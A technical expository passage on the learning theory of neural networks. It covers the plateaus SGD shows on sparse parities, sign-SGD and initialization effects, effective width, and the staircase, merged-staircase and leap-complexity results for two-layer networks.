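Barak and colleagues analyse a complete training run for a simplified PolyNet, which divides the input into k blocks, forms one weighted sum in each block and multiplies the k sums. They assume that each block contains exactly one relevant bit. The weight on the relevant bit in block i is ui.

The output's correlation with the label is the product of all the ui, because the terms that contain irrelevant bits average to zero. The average gradient of the correlation loss is therefore zero on every irrelevant weight. On a relevant weight, it pushes that weight at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1. If training follows the average gradient in very small steps, and all the relevant weights start at the same positive value u, they stay equal and satisfy

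u′ = u^(k−1).

For k = 2 this is ordinary exponential growth. For larger k, growth is slower at first and faster later. The time needed to get from u0 to u is

[ u0^(2−k) − u^(2−k) ] / (k − 2),

and u becomes infinite at the finite time u0^(2−k)/(k − 2). (With a loss that has a minimum, growth would stop once the network fitted the labels.) For k = 4 and a start at u = 0.1, the blow-up comes at time 50, and u is below 1/2 for the first 48 units.

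| Time | Relevant weight u | Correlation with the label, u⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 37.5 | 0.2 | 0.0016 |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 49.5 | 1 | 1 |

By time 37.5 the relevant weights have doubled, but the loss has changed by only 0.0015. Most of the change in the loss comes in the last 1.5 units of time before the correlation reaches 1. One smooth equation produces both the plateau and the sudden drop, without any random event between them.

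A rough count connects this equation to the number of examples. Suppose each relevant weight starts at 1/√d, so the blow-up time is of order d^((k−2)/2). A run of T single-example steps of size η covers a time of ηT, while the random errors in each weight add up to about η√T. These errors must not exceed the initial weight of 1/√d. Since η√T is ηT divided by √T, the condition is

d^((k−2)/2) / √T ≤ 1/√d,

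which means that T must be at least of order d^(k−1). This agrees with the estimate from the Fourier gap. The theorem that Barak and colleagues prove for SGD on this network is weaker. It works at any batch size, but its bound is of order d^(2k−1) steps, or d^7 for k = 4, and it succeeds for only half of the random-sign starts. In the other half, the product of the initial relevant weights is negative, and the exact average gradient shrinks them all towards zero.

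Irrelevant weights keep the classification error flat for even longer. They add random terms to each block's sum, so the sign of the output is close to random until the relevant weight is comparable to the combined size of the other weights in its block. If the initial weights are ±1 and the product of the relevant ones is positive, the error stays above 49% for all but a fraction of order (d/k)^(1−k/2) of the time before blow-up. For d = 400 and k = 4, this is about 96% of that time.

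In the simplified network, the average loss falls all the way from the starting point to the parity, so there is no barrier between them, but the slope at the start is extremely small. The delay therefore comes from this small slope rather than the high barrier that Chen and colleagues mention. The free-energy formula does not include the slope of the path between two regions, so a parity can have the lower free energy long before gradient descent reaches it.

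### Measuring progress on the plateau

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the state of training that helps predict how much longer training will take. Memoryless random search has no such measure, because its past attempts don't help predict how much longer it will take.

The simplest measure is the size of the weights on the relevant bits. In a network made of a single sine-wave neuron, these weights grow steadily while the loss is flat, and the loss falls only once they exceed all the irrelevant weights. However, using this measure requires already knowing which bits are relevant.

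A second measure, the largest change in any weight since the start of training, avoids that problem. During the plateau, each weight follows something like a random walk. The irrelevant weights barely drift, whereas the relevant ones drift slowly in a fixed direction. After t examples, their drift is proportional to t and the random spread to √t, so drift eventually dominates. With the figures for d = 101 and k = 4, the two are equal after about 3 million examples, if the gradient stays close to its initial value. When Barak and colleagues plotted the largest change, they could distinguish a run that was learning from one on random labels, even though the loss looked flat in both.

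Barak and colleagues also calculated the Fourier gap during training, which requires a sum over all 2^d inputs and is practical only for small d. In ten runs of a sine-wave neuron, the gap was positive at the start, though somewhat smaller than the majority function's, and it grew as training continued. Moving the weights therefore strengthened the signal in these runs, but it may weaken it in other cases. They suspect that the scaling gets worse for large d because the weights drift randomly away from their initial values.

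Not all networks plateau. In two-layer networks with the activation z^k, the error fell continuously from early in training when both the width and the batch size were large. ReLU networks plateaued at every batch size. Barak and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it shows that the plateau depends on the architecture as well as on the parity.

### Fewer steps without fewer examples

Growth under u′ = u^(k−1) starts slowly because the gradient is small at first, so an optimiser that ignores the gradient's size can avoid this delay. The sign SGD method of Kou and colleagues keeps only the signs of the gradient entries whose size exceeds a threshold, so every relevant weight moves by the same amount however small its initial gradient was.

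Their network has two layers, fixed output weights of ±1, and z^k as its activation. This activation makes the Fourier gap as clean as possible because its derivative, k(w·x)^(k−1), is a polynomial of degree k − 1 and so has zero correlation with any monomial on k + 1 bits. The average gradient on an irrelevant weight is therefore exactly zero. On a relevant weight, its size is k! times the product of the other relevant weights.

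Kou and colleagues combine the sign update with weight decay and start from random signs. About half the neurons have an output weight whose sign matches the product of their relevant weights. In these neurons the update balances the decay, so the relevant weights stay at ±1. In the remaining neurons the relevant weights shrink. The irrelevant weights in every neuron shrink by a factor of 1 − η at each step, where η is the learning rate. After about (k + 1)(log d)/η steps, little is left except the relevant weights of the matching neurons, which together compute the parity.

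For d = 1,000, k = 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 345 steps. The number of examples is still of order d^(k−1), because each batch must be large enough to make the signs reliable. Comparisons with the posterior should count examples rather than steps, because changing the optimiser and batch size can make a long plateau almost disappear when measured in steps.

The result depends on knowing k in advance, because both the activation and the threshold are chosen to match it. Kou and colleagues note that sign updates, which treat each input coordinate separately, could work less well if the data came in an unknown coordinate system.

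Kou and colleagues review an earlier method with the opposite trade-off. Suzuki and colleagues showed in 2023 that mean-field Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of training for very wide networks, can learn a sparse parity from order d examples, close to the order d log d estimated for the posterior. However, the guarantee requires the numbers of neurons and training steps to be exponential in d. These are upper bounds, so fewer might suffice, but the result doesn't support the idea that noisy training reaches equilibrium quickly.

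### Initial weights and parities of nearly all the bits

The proofs for ReLU networks and for sign SGD both start from random signs. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice of initialization can determine whether a network learns at all when the parity involves all d bits or all but a fixed number of them.

When the label is the parity of all d bits, the weighted sum of a neuron with ±1 weights determines the label, up to a sign fixed for that neuron. If the weights w and an input x differ in s positions, then w·x = d − 2s, and the product of the input bits is (−1)^s times the product of the weights. Each neuron has a correlation of order 1/√d with the parity. Abbe and colleagues prove that with order d^4 ReLU neurons, one step of gradient descent on the output weights is enough for perfect accuracy.

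Gaussian weights break this relation between the sum and the number of differing bits, so two inputs with opposite labels can give almost the same sum, and the average gradient contains almost no information about the label. For any parity on at least half of the bits, Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network of polynomial size does no better than random guessing after polynomially many steps. They assume the correlation loss and a small amount of noise in the gradient. In the proof, they show that the average gradient on the true labels and the average gradient on random labels are exponentially close at the start of training.

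Adding Gaussian noise of order 1/d to the initial signs does not impair learning of the full parity. Their analysis indicates that noise of a large enough constant size prevents learning, but the effect of noise levels in between is unknown. These negative results do not apply to parities of a fixed number of bits, which Barak and colleagues' networks learned from both Gaussian weights and random signs. The results do confirm that the number of candidate parities does not fully determine how hard the problem is.

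### What kind of width helps

Barak and colleagues found little benefit from adding neurons, whereas Edelman and colleagues proved that a larger network can compensate for less precise gradients. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, suggest a way to reconcile these results. They measure a network's effective width, which is roughly the number of different functions needed to approximate what all its neurons compute. A network with many similar neurons can have a small effective width.

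For parities, the count uses the absolute value of every weight, because changing the signs of a neuron's weights does not change the size of its correlation with any parity. Suppose a network's hidden weights do not move when every gradient entry comes back as zero. For such a network to find any k-bit parity from gradients with error up to τ, its initial effective width must be at least of order d^(k−1)τ². If the error comes from averaging n examples, τ² is about 1/n, so the product of n and the effective width must be at least of order d^(k−1).

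Singh and colleagues also construct networks that match this bound up to logarithmic factors. Each neuron reads only a pool of s input bits. A smaller pool gives a stronger signal, of order s^(−(k−1)/2), so about s^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it. But the relevant bits must lie in the same pool, apart from the one whose gradient the learner is checking, and covering all possibilities takes about (d/s)^(k−1) pools. For d = 1,000 and k = 4, leaving out constants and logarithms, the choices include:

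| Bits read by each neuron | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | a few | 1 billion |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 1 million | 1,000 |

Width can thus replace examples if the neurons are connected to different parts of the input. Neurons connected to every bit by random-sign weights become identical once the signs are removed, so their effective width in this sense is 1, however many there are. Uniform and Gaussian weights give more variety, but each neuron is still connected to the whole input, which may be why three million neurons had so little advantage in Barak and colleagues' experiments.

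## Staircase functions: variables added one at a time

Gradient descent can find the bits of a parity one at a time if simpler products of the same bits are added to the target. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer ReLU network by ordinary SGD on inputs of 30 bits. When the target was a single product of ten bits, which can be chosen in about 30 million ways, the network made no visible progress. They then added the nine shorter products z1, z1z2 and so on, up to z1z2…z9, to the target. With the same settings, the same network reduced its error almost to zero, and its correlations with the ten products rose in order of degree.

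A function has the staircase property if each of its monomials on two or more bits contains another of its monomials with exactly one bit fewer. The monomials' nonzero weights must also have absolute values between 1/M and M, so that no step is too small to detect. Abbe and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn any such function in time polynomial in d, M, the number of monomials and the inverse of the allowed error.

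### A network that multiplies its own outputs

The network in this theorem is unusual. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, and the network's output is the sum of all the neurons. Squaring lets a neuron multiply two bits, because

z1z2 = ½(z1 + z2)² − 1.

The neurons form many layers, with sparse random connections to the input bits and the previous layer. The connections are so sparse that a neuron is unlikely to have more than two nonzero inputs.

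The training rule is also unusual. All weights start at zero, and the algorithm trains one neuron at a time, layer by layer. It perturbs each neuron's weights slightly, runs SGD on those weights alone until the gradient is small, and then sets the smallest weights to zero.

Suppose the target is z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3. A neuron connected to z2 and the constant 1 could compute z2, but z2 has no correlation with the target, so the neuron's output stays at zero. The first useful neuron is connected to z1 and the constant. It learns z1, which leaves an error of z1z2 + z1z2z3. Later the algorithm reaches a neuron connected to the z1 neuron and the input z2, and that neuron learns z1z2. A neuron connected to the z1z2 neuron and the input z3 then learns the last term, z1z2z3.

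Small errors in one neuron could grow exponentially as later neurons multiply them. To prevent this, Abbe and colleagues penalise weights on earlier neurons more heavily than weights on the input bits, which contain no error. They describe the unusual features as technical aids to the proof and conjecture that ordinary ReLU networks also learn staircases efficiently.

Besides helping the proof, the random connections keep information about the target out of the architecture, since every possible connection within a layer has the same probability. This matters because a network with carefully designed connections and initial weights can imitate almost any learning algorithm, so a theorem about such a network would reveal little about gradient descent.

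A staircase function without its lower steps contains only the products z1z2…zj for j from d/2 to d. A statistical query learner can find these products easily by working downwards. It starts from the longest, which is known because it contains every bit, and finds each shorter one by testing which bit to remove, using at most d queries per step. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent on a network with random, symmetric connections cannot learn this function, because gradient descent has to start from the short products.

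### The merged-staircase property

The 2021 theorem does not give the power of d in the training time or identify the functions that training fails to learn. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) addressed both questions for a fully connected two-layer network trained by batch SGD. They asked which functions of P bits the network can learn from order d examples when P stays fixed and d grows.

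Their answer depends on the merged-staircase property, which is weaker than the staircase property. A function has the merged-staircase property if its monomials can be ordered so that each contains at most one variable that has not appeared in the earlier ones.

| Function | New variables in each monomial, best order | Merged staircase? |
|---|---|---|
| z1 + z1z2 + z2z3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| z1 + z2 + z3 + z4 + z1z2z3z4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
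| z1 + z1z2z3 | 1, 2 | No |
| z1z2z3 | 3 | No |

The two functions that meet the new condition both lack the original staircase property. The function z1 + z1z2 + z2z3 contains z2z3 but neither z2 nor z3 as a separate term. The second function contains z1z2z3z4 but no product of exactly three of those variables. The new condition allows both because a monomial can combine variables from several earlier monomials.

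One can test a function for the staircase property by keeping a list of the variables found so far and repeatedly accepting any monomial with at most one variable outside the list, then adding that variable to the list. The order of acceptance does not affect the final list, because accepting one monomial never disqualifies another. If the process stops before accepting every monomial, each remaining monomial contains at least two variables that are not on the list.

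### How each weight starts the next

Take z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 again, now with the two-layer network. Let a be the output weight of one hidden neuron, and let u1, u2 and u3 be its weights on the three relevant bits. Suppose these three weights start at zero and ignore the irrelevant bits. Training follows the average gradient, and s measures training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Early in training the network's output is close to zero, so the weight on bit i changes at the rate

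ui′ = a · E[ h(z) · zi · σ′(u1z1 + u2z2 + u3z3) ],

where h is the target and E is the average over inputs. Write m1, m2 and m3 for the first three derivatives of the activation σ at zero.

For the first bit, h·z1 = 1 + z2 + z2z3. The constant 1 produces a rate of a·m1 even when every weight is zero, so u1 starts to grow immediately.

For the second bit, h·z2 = z1z2 + z1 + z1z3. The largest contribution comes from z1, whose correlation with σ′ is about m2u1. The rate is therefore about a·m2·u1, which is zero at the start and rises with u1.

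For the third bit, h·z3 = z1z3 + z1z2z3 + z1z2. The z1z2 term contributes the most, so the third weight grows at a rate of about a·m3·u1·u2 and can grow only after the other two weights have grown.

If a and the three derivatives all equal 1, the solutions are u1 = s, u2 = s²/2 and u3 = s⁴/8, to leading order for small s:

| Training time s | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
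| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |

With a fourth step, the next weight would grow like s⁸. For the parity z1z2z3, each weight changes at a rate of a·m3 times the product of the other two weights, so if all three start at zero, they stay there.

The derivatives m1, m2 and m3 must not be zero, which rules out an ordinary sigmoid because its m2 is 0. Abbe and colleagues use a network without constants inside its neurons. A sigmoid minus ½ is an odd function, so with ordinary sigmoids this network could compute only a constant plus an odd function. It could not compute z1z2, which is even. In their simulations, they avoid this problem by shifting the sigmoid sideways.

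To prove that the network fits the function, and not only that its weights grow, Abbe and colleagues train the hidden weights for a short time, then hold them fixed and train only the output weights. They draw each neuron's initial output weight a uniformly between −1 and 1. The neuron's three hidden weights are proportional to a, a² and a⁴. Its correlation with a monomial is roughly proportional to the product of the weights on the monomial's bits, which gives a³ for z1z2, a⁵ for z1z3, a⁶ for z2z3 and a⁷ for z1z2z3. Each of the eight possible monomials, including the constant, therefore has its own power of a, from a⁰ to a⁷.

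Different powers of a are linearly independent, so neurons with many values of a can combine to give any function of the three bits. Training the output weights is then a least-squares problem, and the error falls exponentially. The same argument works for every staircase α1z1 + α2z1z2 + … + αPz1z2…zP with nonzero coefficients.

### The limit of long inputs

In real networks, the relevant weights start close to zero, though not exactly at zero, when inputs are long. Each initial weight is about 1/√d, so a neuron's P relevant weights tend to zero as d grows. Each irrelevant weight also shrinks, but there are about d of them, so the sum of their squares stays roughly constant. Their contribution to the neuron's input is a sum of many small independent terms, which behaves like a single Gaussian random number.

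In the limit, P + 2 numbers therefore describe a neuron:

- its output weight a
- its P weights on the relevant bits, which start at zero
- the combined size of its irrelevant weights

The network has infinitely many neurons, and training follows the exact average gradient. The irrelevant bits do not affect the output, because their effects on different neurons cancel. Abbe and colleagues call this the dimension-free dynamics because d no longer appears in the equations.

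They also bound the distance between the limit and a real training run. For a network of N neurons with step size η and batches of b examples, where b is at most d, the difference between the two outputs is at most a constant times

√((P + log d)/d) + √(log N/N) + √(η(d + log N)/b).

The constant depends on the training time s but not on d. The first term is small when the input is long, and the second is small when the network is wide. To make the third small, the step size η must be a small constant times b/d. Training for time s takes s/η steps and uses sb/η examples, which with this step size is a constant multiple of s·d.

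This bound makes learning from order d examples equivalent to success in the limit. If the limit reaches error ε at some finite time, a real run with a large enough multiple of d examples follows it closely enough to succeed. Conversely, if real runs succeed for all large d within a bounded training time, the limit must also reach a small error, because it stays close to them. The hyperparameters may depend on the function, but they must work for every position of the relevant bits.

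Abbe and colleagues define learnability with a bound on training time, so the equivalence does not cover every way of using order d examples. It excludes Suzuki and colleagues' result for parities because their guarantee allows exponentially many steps.

Abbe and colleagues compared the limit with real training on the four-step staircase. They used d = 100, a network of 100 neurons, batches of 150 examples, a step size of ½ and a shifted sigmoid, and they trained both layers at once. Averaged over ten runs, the network's error and its coefficients on the four monomials stayed close to their values in the limit until training converged. The network learned the monomials in order of degree. The theory describes training well at this moderate size, although the proved bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with a power of the training time.

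For the staircase, the number of examples SGD needs is also close to the free-energy estimate for the posterior, whereas on parity the two differed by a large power of d. The estimate is again at most order d log d for a network of fixed width.

### Why z1 + z1z2z3 gets stuck

In the limit, gradient descent cannot learn a function that lacks the merged-staircase property. The proof is clearest for z1 + z1z2z3, whose second monomial adds two new variables at once.

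Multiplying the target by z2 gives z1z2 + z1z3. Multiplying it by z3 gives z1z3 + z1z2, which is the same expression. The weights u2 and u3 therefore follow equations that are identical after swapping the two variables. Since both start at zero, they stay equal. Call their common value u, and again leave out the network's own output and the irrelevant bits. Then

u′ = a · E[ z1 · (z2 + z3) · σ′(z1u1 + (z2 + z3)u) ].

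The sum z2 + z3 is 2 a quarter of the time, −2 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. Averaging over it leaves

u′ = (a/2) · E[ z1 · (σ′(z1u1 + 2u) − σ′(z1u1 − 2u)) ].

The two arguments of σ′ differ by 4u. By the mean value theorem, the difference between the values of σ′ is 4u times a value of σ″. The rate therefore has the form

u′ = 2a · C · u,

where C is never larger in size than the largest value of σ″. A quantity whose growth is proportional to its own size cannot leave zero, so u stays at zero for ever. The first weight, u1, grows normally and the network can fit z1, but its output never depends on z2 or z3. Its error therefore never falls below 1, the squared weight on z1z2z3.

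The general proof uses the variables that the test for a merged staircase never reaches. Every leftover monomial contains at least two of them. The gradient for one of these variables removes it from the monomial but leaves another, so the correlation with σ′ is proportional to the remaining variable's weight. The network's own output contributes terms with the same property. The largest weight on an unreached variable therefore grows at a rate no greater than a multiple of itself, so all of these weights stay at zero. The error is then at least the sum of the squared coefficients on the leftover monomials, for any activation, regularisation and learning-rate schedule that satisfy the theorem's smoothness and boundedness conditions.

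The argument requires d to go to infinity. At finite d the weights start near 1/√d, so training can eventually escape, but the number of examples it needs grows faster than d. Abbe and colleagues ran simulations that left steps out of the four-step staircase, and SGD escaped after about d² examples for z1 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4 and about d^2.7 for z1 + z1z2z3z4.

### Almost every merged staircase is learnable

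The converse is nearly true. Abbe and colleagues prove that if a set of monomials has the merged-staircase property, the network can learn a weighted sum of them from order d examples, for all coefficients except a set of zero volume.

Their proof uses polynomials in the target's coefficients and the initial output weight to approximate the hidden weights after a short period of training. The network can fit the target if a certain determinant, which is also a polynomial, is not zero. Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of zero volume, so it is enough to show that the determinant is nonzero at one point.

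This proof uses the activation (1 + x)^L on the interval from −1 to 1, with L = 2^(8P). The degree is about 17 million when P = 3, which nobody would use in practice. The result also holds for almost every polynomial of degree L or higher. For general smooth activations, the proof requires perturbing the activation slightly during training.

The function z1 + z2 + z1z3 + z2z4 shows why there have to be exceptions. Its monomials, taken in the order written, add one variable at a time. But the function stays the same if we swap z1 with z2 and z3 with z4 simultaneously. In the limit, every relevant weight starts at zero, so training preserves this symmetry, and every neuron has u1 = u2 and u3 = u4 throughout.

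The output can then depend on the relevant bits only through z1 + z2 and z3 + z4. Swapping z1 and z2 alone leaves it unchanged, although the same swap changes the target. The network must therefore give the same coefficient, c, to all four of the products z1z3, z1z4, z2z3 and z2z4. The target's coefficients on these products are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The error from these four terms alone is

2(1 − c)² + 2c²,

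which is smallest at c = ½, where it equals 1. A network that always outputs zero has error 4, so the network can remove at most three quarters of the error.

The network can still learn some symmetric functions. It can learn z1 + z2, for example, because that function requires equal weights. The function z1 + z2 + z3 + z1z2z3 is also unchanged by any reordering of its variables, and neurons with equal weights can represent it exactly because its value depends only on z1 + z2 + z3. In a simulation of the limit, however, the error stayed well above zero. When Abbe and colleagues changed the coefficients on z2 and z3 from 1 to 0.99 and 1.01, the network learned the modified function. They do not claim that the symmetric functions are the only exceptions, and there is no complete description of the set of exceptions.

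A result for "almost every" function also doesn't rule out slow learning near an exception. The constant in front of d can depend on the function, and the theorem doesn't bound it as the coefficients approach a symmetric case.

Training and the posterior can also differ on the symmetric exceptions. The posterior for z1 + z2 + z1z3 + z2z4 has the same symmetry as the target, but individual networks drawn from it need not. It includes networks in which one neuron has a large u1 and a small u2 while another has the reverse, and such networks can compute the function. Training in the limit never reaches them because every neuron starts with the same relevant weights, a restriction the free-energy formula does not include.

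### Why fixed features cannot climb

A kernel method, or any other linear method, uses features that are fixed without the labels and fits only a weighted sum of them. The features can be random neurons, or those of a network so wide that its hidden weights barely change during training. Abbe and colleagues prove that such methods need order d^k examples to learn a function of degree k, even a staircase.

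The main idea is a count of dimensions. Given n inputs, a regularised linear method always produces a function in a space of at most n dimensions, and the labels only determine which function in that space it chooses. Because the C(d, k) monomials of degree k are orthogonal, a space of n dimensions contains, on average, at most a fraction n/C(d, k) of the squared length of each one. If the relevant bits could be anywhere, the average error from the degree-k term is therefore at least

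1 − n/C(d, k).

With d = 100 and k = 4, there are about 3.9 million degree-4 monomials. A kernel method with a million examples would still leave an average error of at least 0.74 from the term z1z2z3z4. This bound is the same for the parity and the staircase because it depends only on the degree-4 term. The staircase's other terms, z1, z1z2 and z1z2z3, do not help a method whose features are fixed.

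A learner can make much better use of the staircase when its queries can depend on earlier answers. With d = 100, it can find z1 by testing 100 single bits, then z1z2 by testing 99 products, and so on, using at most 394 queries in total. SGD gains a similar advantage because its hidden weights change during training.

The difference is even larger when P, the number of steps in the staircase, grows with d. A linear method then needs a number of examples that grows faster than any fixed power of d, while SGD on a two-layer network still needs only polynomially many if P grows slowly enough.

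### What order d leaves out

The constant in "order d" depends on P, and the known bound on it is enormous. Abbe and colleagues estimate that their proof techniques give a number of examples proportional to e^(e^P)·d. For P = 4, the first factor is about 5 × 10²³. If the target contains every relevant bit as a separate term, a factor exponential in P is enough. They conjecture that a two-layer network cannot avoid exponential dependence on P. Their simulation with P = 4 needed far fewer examples than the bound, so the bound is a poor guide to small cases, but the simulation does not show how the required number of examples grows with the number of steps in the staircase.

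The theorems also assume that SGD sees each example only once and minimises the squared error. Reusing examples or changing the loss can make some functions outside the class easier to learn. The limit also does not determine how long those functions take to learn under ordinary one-pass training, because the approximation breaks down beyond order d steps, as Abbe and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper.

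More layers can reduce the cost of having many relevant bits. The 2021 theorem already allowed staircases with any number of steps, at a cost polynomial in d. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, extend this to functions in which each new monomial is a product of a limited number of earlier monomials or single bits. For eight bits, one of their functions is a weighted sum of

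- z1z2, z3z4, z5z6 and z7z8
- z1z2z3z4 and z5z6z7z8
- z1z2z3z4z5z6z7z8

This isn't a merged staircase, because z1z2 adds two variables at once. A deep network can still build each row by multiplying pairs from the row above. The degree therefore doubles with every layer, and log₂ d rows are enough to include all the bits.

Ren and colleagues prove that a network with about log₂ d layers can learn these functions in polynomial time. They also prove that networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth activations and limited weight sizes cannot even approximate them for large d. Their root-mean-square error is at least ¼, on a target whose root-mean-square size is 1.

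The training method again differs greatly from ordinary SGD. It takes every product of up to two features found so far, fits their coefficients one at a time and discards those that are too small. For these functions, the theorem uses on the order of d^10 examples for each layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ren and colleagues leave open the case of standard architectures with all layers trained together.

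## Larger leaps: one plateau for each group of new variables

The merged-staircase theorem shows that SGD needs more than order d examples to learn z1 + z1z2z3, but not how many more. To estimate the number, Abbe and colleagues count how many new variables a network has to find at once. They call the largest such count the leap of the function.

### Computing the leap

When a function's monomials are put in some order, each one brings in a certain number of variables that no earlier monomial contains. The largest of these numbers depends on the order, and the leap is the smallest value it can take. A function has the merged-staircase property exactly when its leap is at most 1.

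| Function | New variables in each monomial, best order | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| z1 + z1z2z3 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| z1 + z1z2z3 + z2z3z4z5z6z7 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |
| z1 + z2z3z4z5z6z7 | 1, 6 | 6 |
| z1z2z3z4z5z6z7 | 7 | 7 |

The functions with leaps 4 and 6 differ only in the term z1z2z3, which the leap-4 function includes. Because that term introduces z2 and z3, the long product adds four new variables instead of six.

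Always taking the monomial with the fewest new variables gives a best order, so there is no need to try every order. Let L be the largest number of new variables that a best order adds at any step. At any point in the procedure, consider the first monomial in that best order that the procedure has not yet used. The procedure has already used every monomial before it, so this one adds at most L new variables. The procedure takes the monomial that adds the fewest, so its next choice also adds at most L.

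### The conjecture and its exponent

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD learns a function of leap L in about

d^max(L − 1, 1)

steps, up to logarithmic factors, and that it cannot succeed in fewer. Each step takes about d operations per neuron, so a network of fixed size needs a total time of about d^max(L, 2). The conjecture concerns the squared error, a fixed number of relevant variables, and fully connected networks whose initial weights have a distribution that rotation does not change, such as a Gaussian. As with merged staircases, it allows exceptions for a set of coefficients of zero volume.

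The exponent is derived in the same way as for parity. If a neuron has to find k new variables at once, with k at least 3, its weights on them start near d^(−1/2) and grow as in u′ = u^(k−1), so the training time is of order d^((k−2)/2). The step size η must be at most about d^(−k/2), or the random errors of single-example gradients would overwhelm the initial weights. Dividing the training time by the step size gives d^(k−1) steps. For k = 4 and d = 100, the training time is 100 and the step size is 0.0001, which gives a million steps.

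The weight grows differently for smaller leaps. When k = 2, it grows exponentially for a time of about ½ log d, so the same limit on the noise gives about d log² d steps. When k = 1, it grows at a constant rate from the start, and the number of steps is of order d. The step counts for leaps of 1 and 2 therefore have the same power of d, which is why the formula contains a maximum.

The same count applies to every later group of variables. Once the network has found some variables, their weights are of order one, so they contribute only a constant factor to the gradient of the next monomial. The length of the next plateau therefore depends only on the number of new variables.

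Meanwhile the irrelevant weights hardly move. The average gradient of an irrelevant weight v is proportional to u^k·v, because y times an irrelevant input is a product of k + 1 variables. With the constants set to 1, log v grows at the rate u^k, which equals u·u′. By the time u reaches 1, log v has risen by at most ½, so v is at most 1.65 times its initial size and still of order d^(−1/2).

The group's 2022 simulations of staircases with missing steps do not match the conjecture closely. The measured exponents were about 2 for a leap of 2 and 2.7 for a leap of 3, where the conjecture gives 1 and 2. Logarithmic factors explain part of the difference, since d log² d grows like d^1.4 when d is near 100, but they do not explain all of it at leap 2. The conjectured exponents may therefore appear only for much longer inputs.

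### Four plateaus in one training run

Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 300 neurons on

z1 + z1z2…z5 + z1z2…z9 + z1z2…z14

with d = 100. They used a shifted sigmoid activation, trained both layers at once and kept the step size constant. The four monomials bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. As with the four-step staircase, the error starts at 4 and falls by 1 with each monomial.

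| Monomial | New variables | Approximate steps | With d = 100 | Error once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | d | 100 | 3 |
| z1…z5 | 4 | d³ | 1 million | 2 |
| z1…z9 | 4 | d³ | 1 million | 1 |
| z1…z14 | 5 | d⁴ | 100 million | 0 |

The network learned the monomials in this order and at roughly these times, with a plateau before each drop. A simulation at one input length can confirm the orders of magnitude but not the exponents. If the target were the last product alone, its leap would be 14 and the conjecture would give d^13 steps, or 10^26.

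A search by correlational queries proceeds in similar stages. A learner can first test the 100 single bits, then the 3.8 million ways to add four bits to z1, then the 3.2 million ways to add four more, and finally the 46.5 million ways to add the last five. The last stage accounts for 87% of the 53 million queries. As in SGD, the largest leap dominates because each stage searches only among the variables that are still unknown.

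The free-energy estimate implies that the posterior needs far fewer examples than SGD. Thirty ReLU neurons can compute the whole target, with two for z1 and five, nine and fourteen for the longer products. With d = 100 they have 3,060 weights, so λ is at most 1,530. If the labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1, learning the last term reduces the loss by ½ nat per example. The leading-order formula then puts the last crossing no later than n / log n = 3,060, which is about 32,000 examples, compared with about 100 million for SGD. The cautions about finite n and growing d for parity also apply here.

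In both accounts, the network can learn in stages from simple to complex, but the spacing of the stages differs. All the posterior's crossings come within the first few tens of thousands of examples, whereas each SGD plateau can be many powers of ten longer than the one before.

### Longer descriptions, shorter training

Adding terms to a target makes it longer to describe but can make it much faster to learn. Abbe and colleagues compare the product z1…z2k with two targets that include extra terms. The figures below are for k = 4 and d = 100, and the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of ways to place the target among the inputs.

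| Target | Bits needed to specify it | Leap | Online SGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1…z8 | 37 | 8 | d⁷ = 10^14 |
| z1…z4 + z1…z8 | 44 | 4 | d³ = 10^6 |
| z1 + z1z2 + … + z1…z8 | 53 | 1 | d = 100 |

A kernel method needs at least order d⁸ = 10^16 examples for each of the three targets, since they all have degree 8. A Bayesian learner who knew the form of the target would need slightly more information for the easier targets than for the hardest one. But SGD needs fewer steps for the easier targets, and the number varies by a factor of 10^12 across the three.

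An added term helps only if it introduces variables that appear in the longer product. Adding z9 to z1…z8 leaves the leap at 8, because z9 is not in that product. The size of the coefficient matters less, because the leap depends only on which coefficients are nonzero.

Suppose the shorter product z1…z4 has a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 1. Its gradient is then 100 times weaker, and by the count above SGD needs 100² times as many steps to find its variables, which raises the number from 10^6 to 10^10. Even if the weak term slowed the next stage by the same factor, the total would still be of order 10^10, which is 10,000 times fewer steps than for z1…z8 alone. Yet the term contributes just 0.0001 to the squared error. With noise of variance 1, omitting it lowers the log-likelihood of 32,000 examples by about 1.6 nats. A term can therefore barely affect the free energy and still determine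 whether SGD finishes in a practical time.

### Gaussian inputs and the information exponent

The upper bounds that Abbe and colleagues prove concern Gaussian inputs, where each variable can take any real value. The square of a variable is then no longer constant, so powers matter as well as products. The Hermite polynomials

He1(x) = x, He2(x) = x² − 1, He3(x) = x³ − 3x

and their higher-degree successors replace the single bits, because different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. Every function of finite variance is a weighted sum of products of Hermite polynomials in different variables.

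The leap now counts each new variable as many times as its degree. He3(z1) has leap 3, the same as z1z2z3. In both cases a relevant weight starts near d^(−1/2) and has an average gradient of order d^(−1). The function He2(z1) + He2(z2) + He2(z3) + He3(z1)He8(z3) has degree 11 but leap only 2, because the last product contains no new variable.

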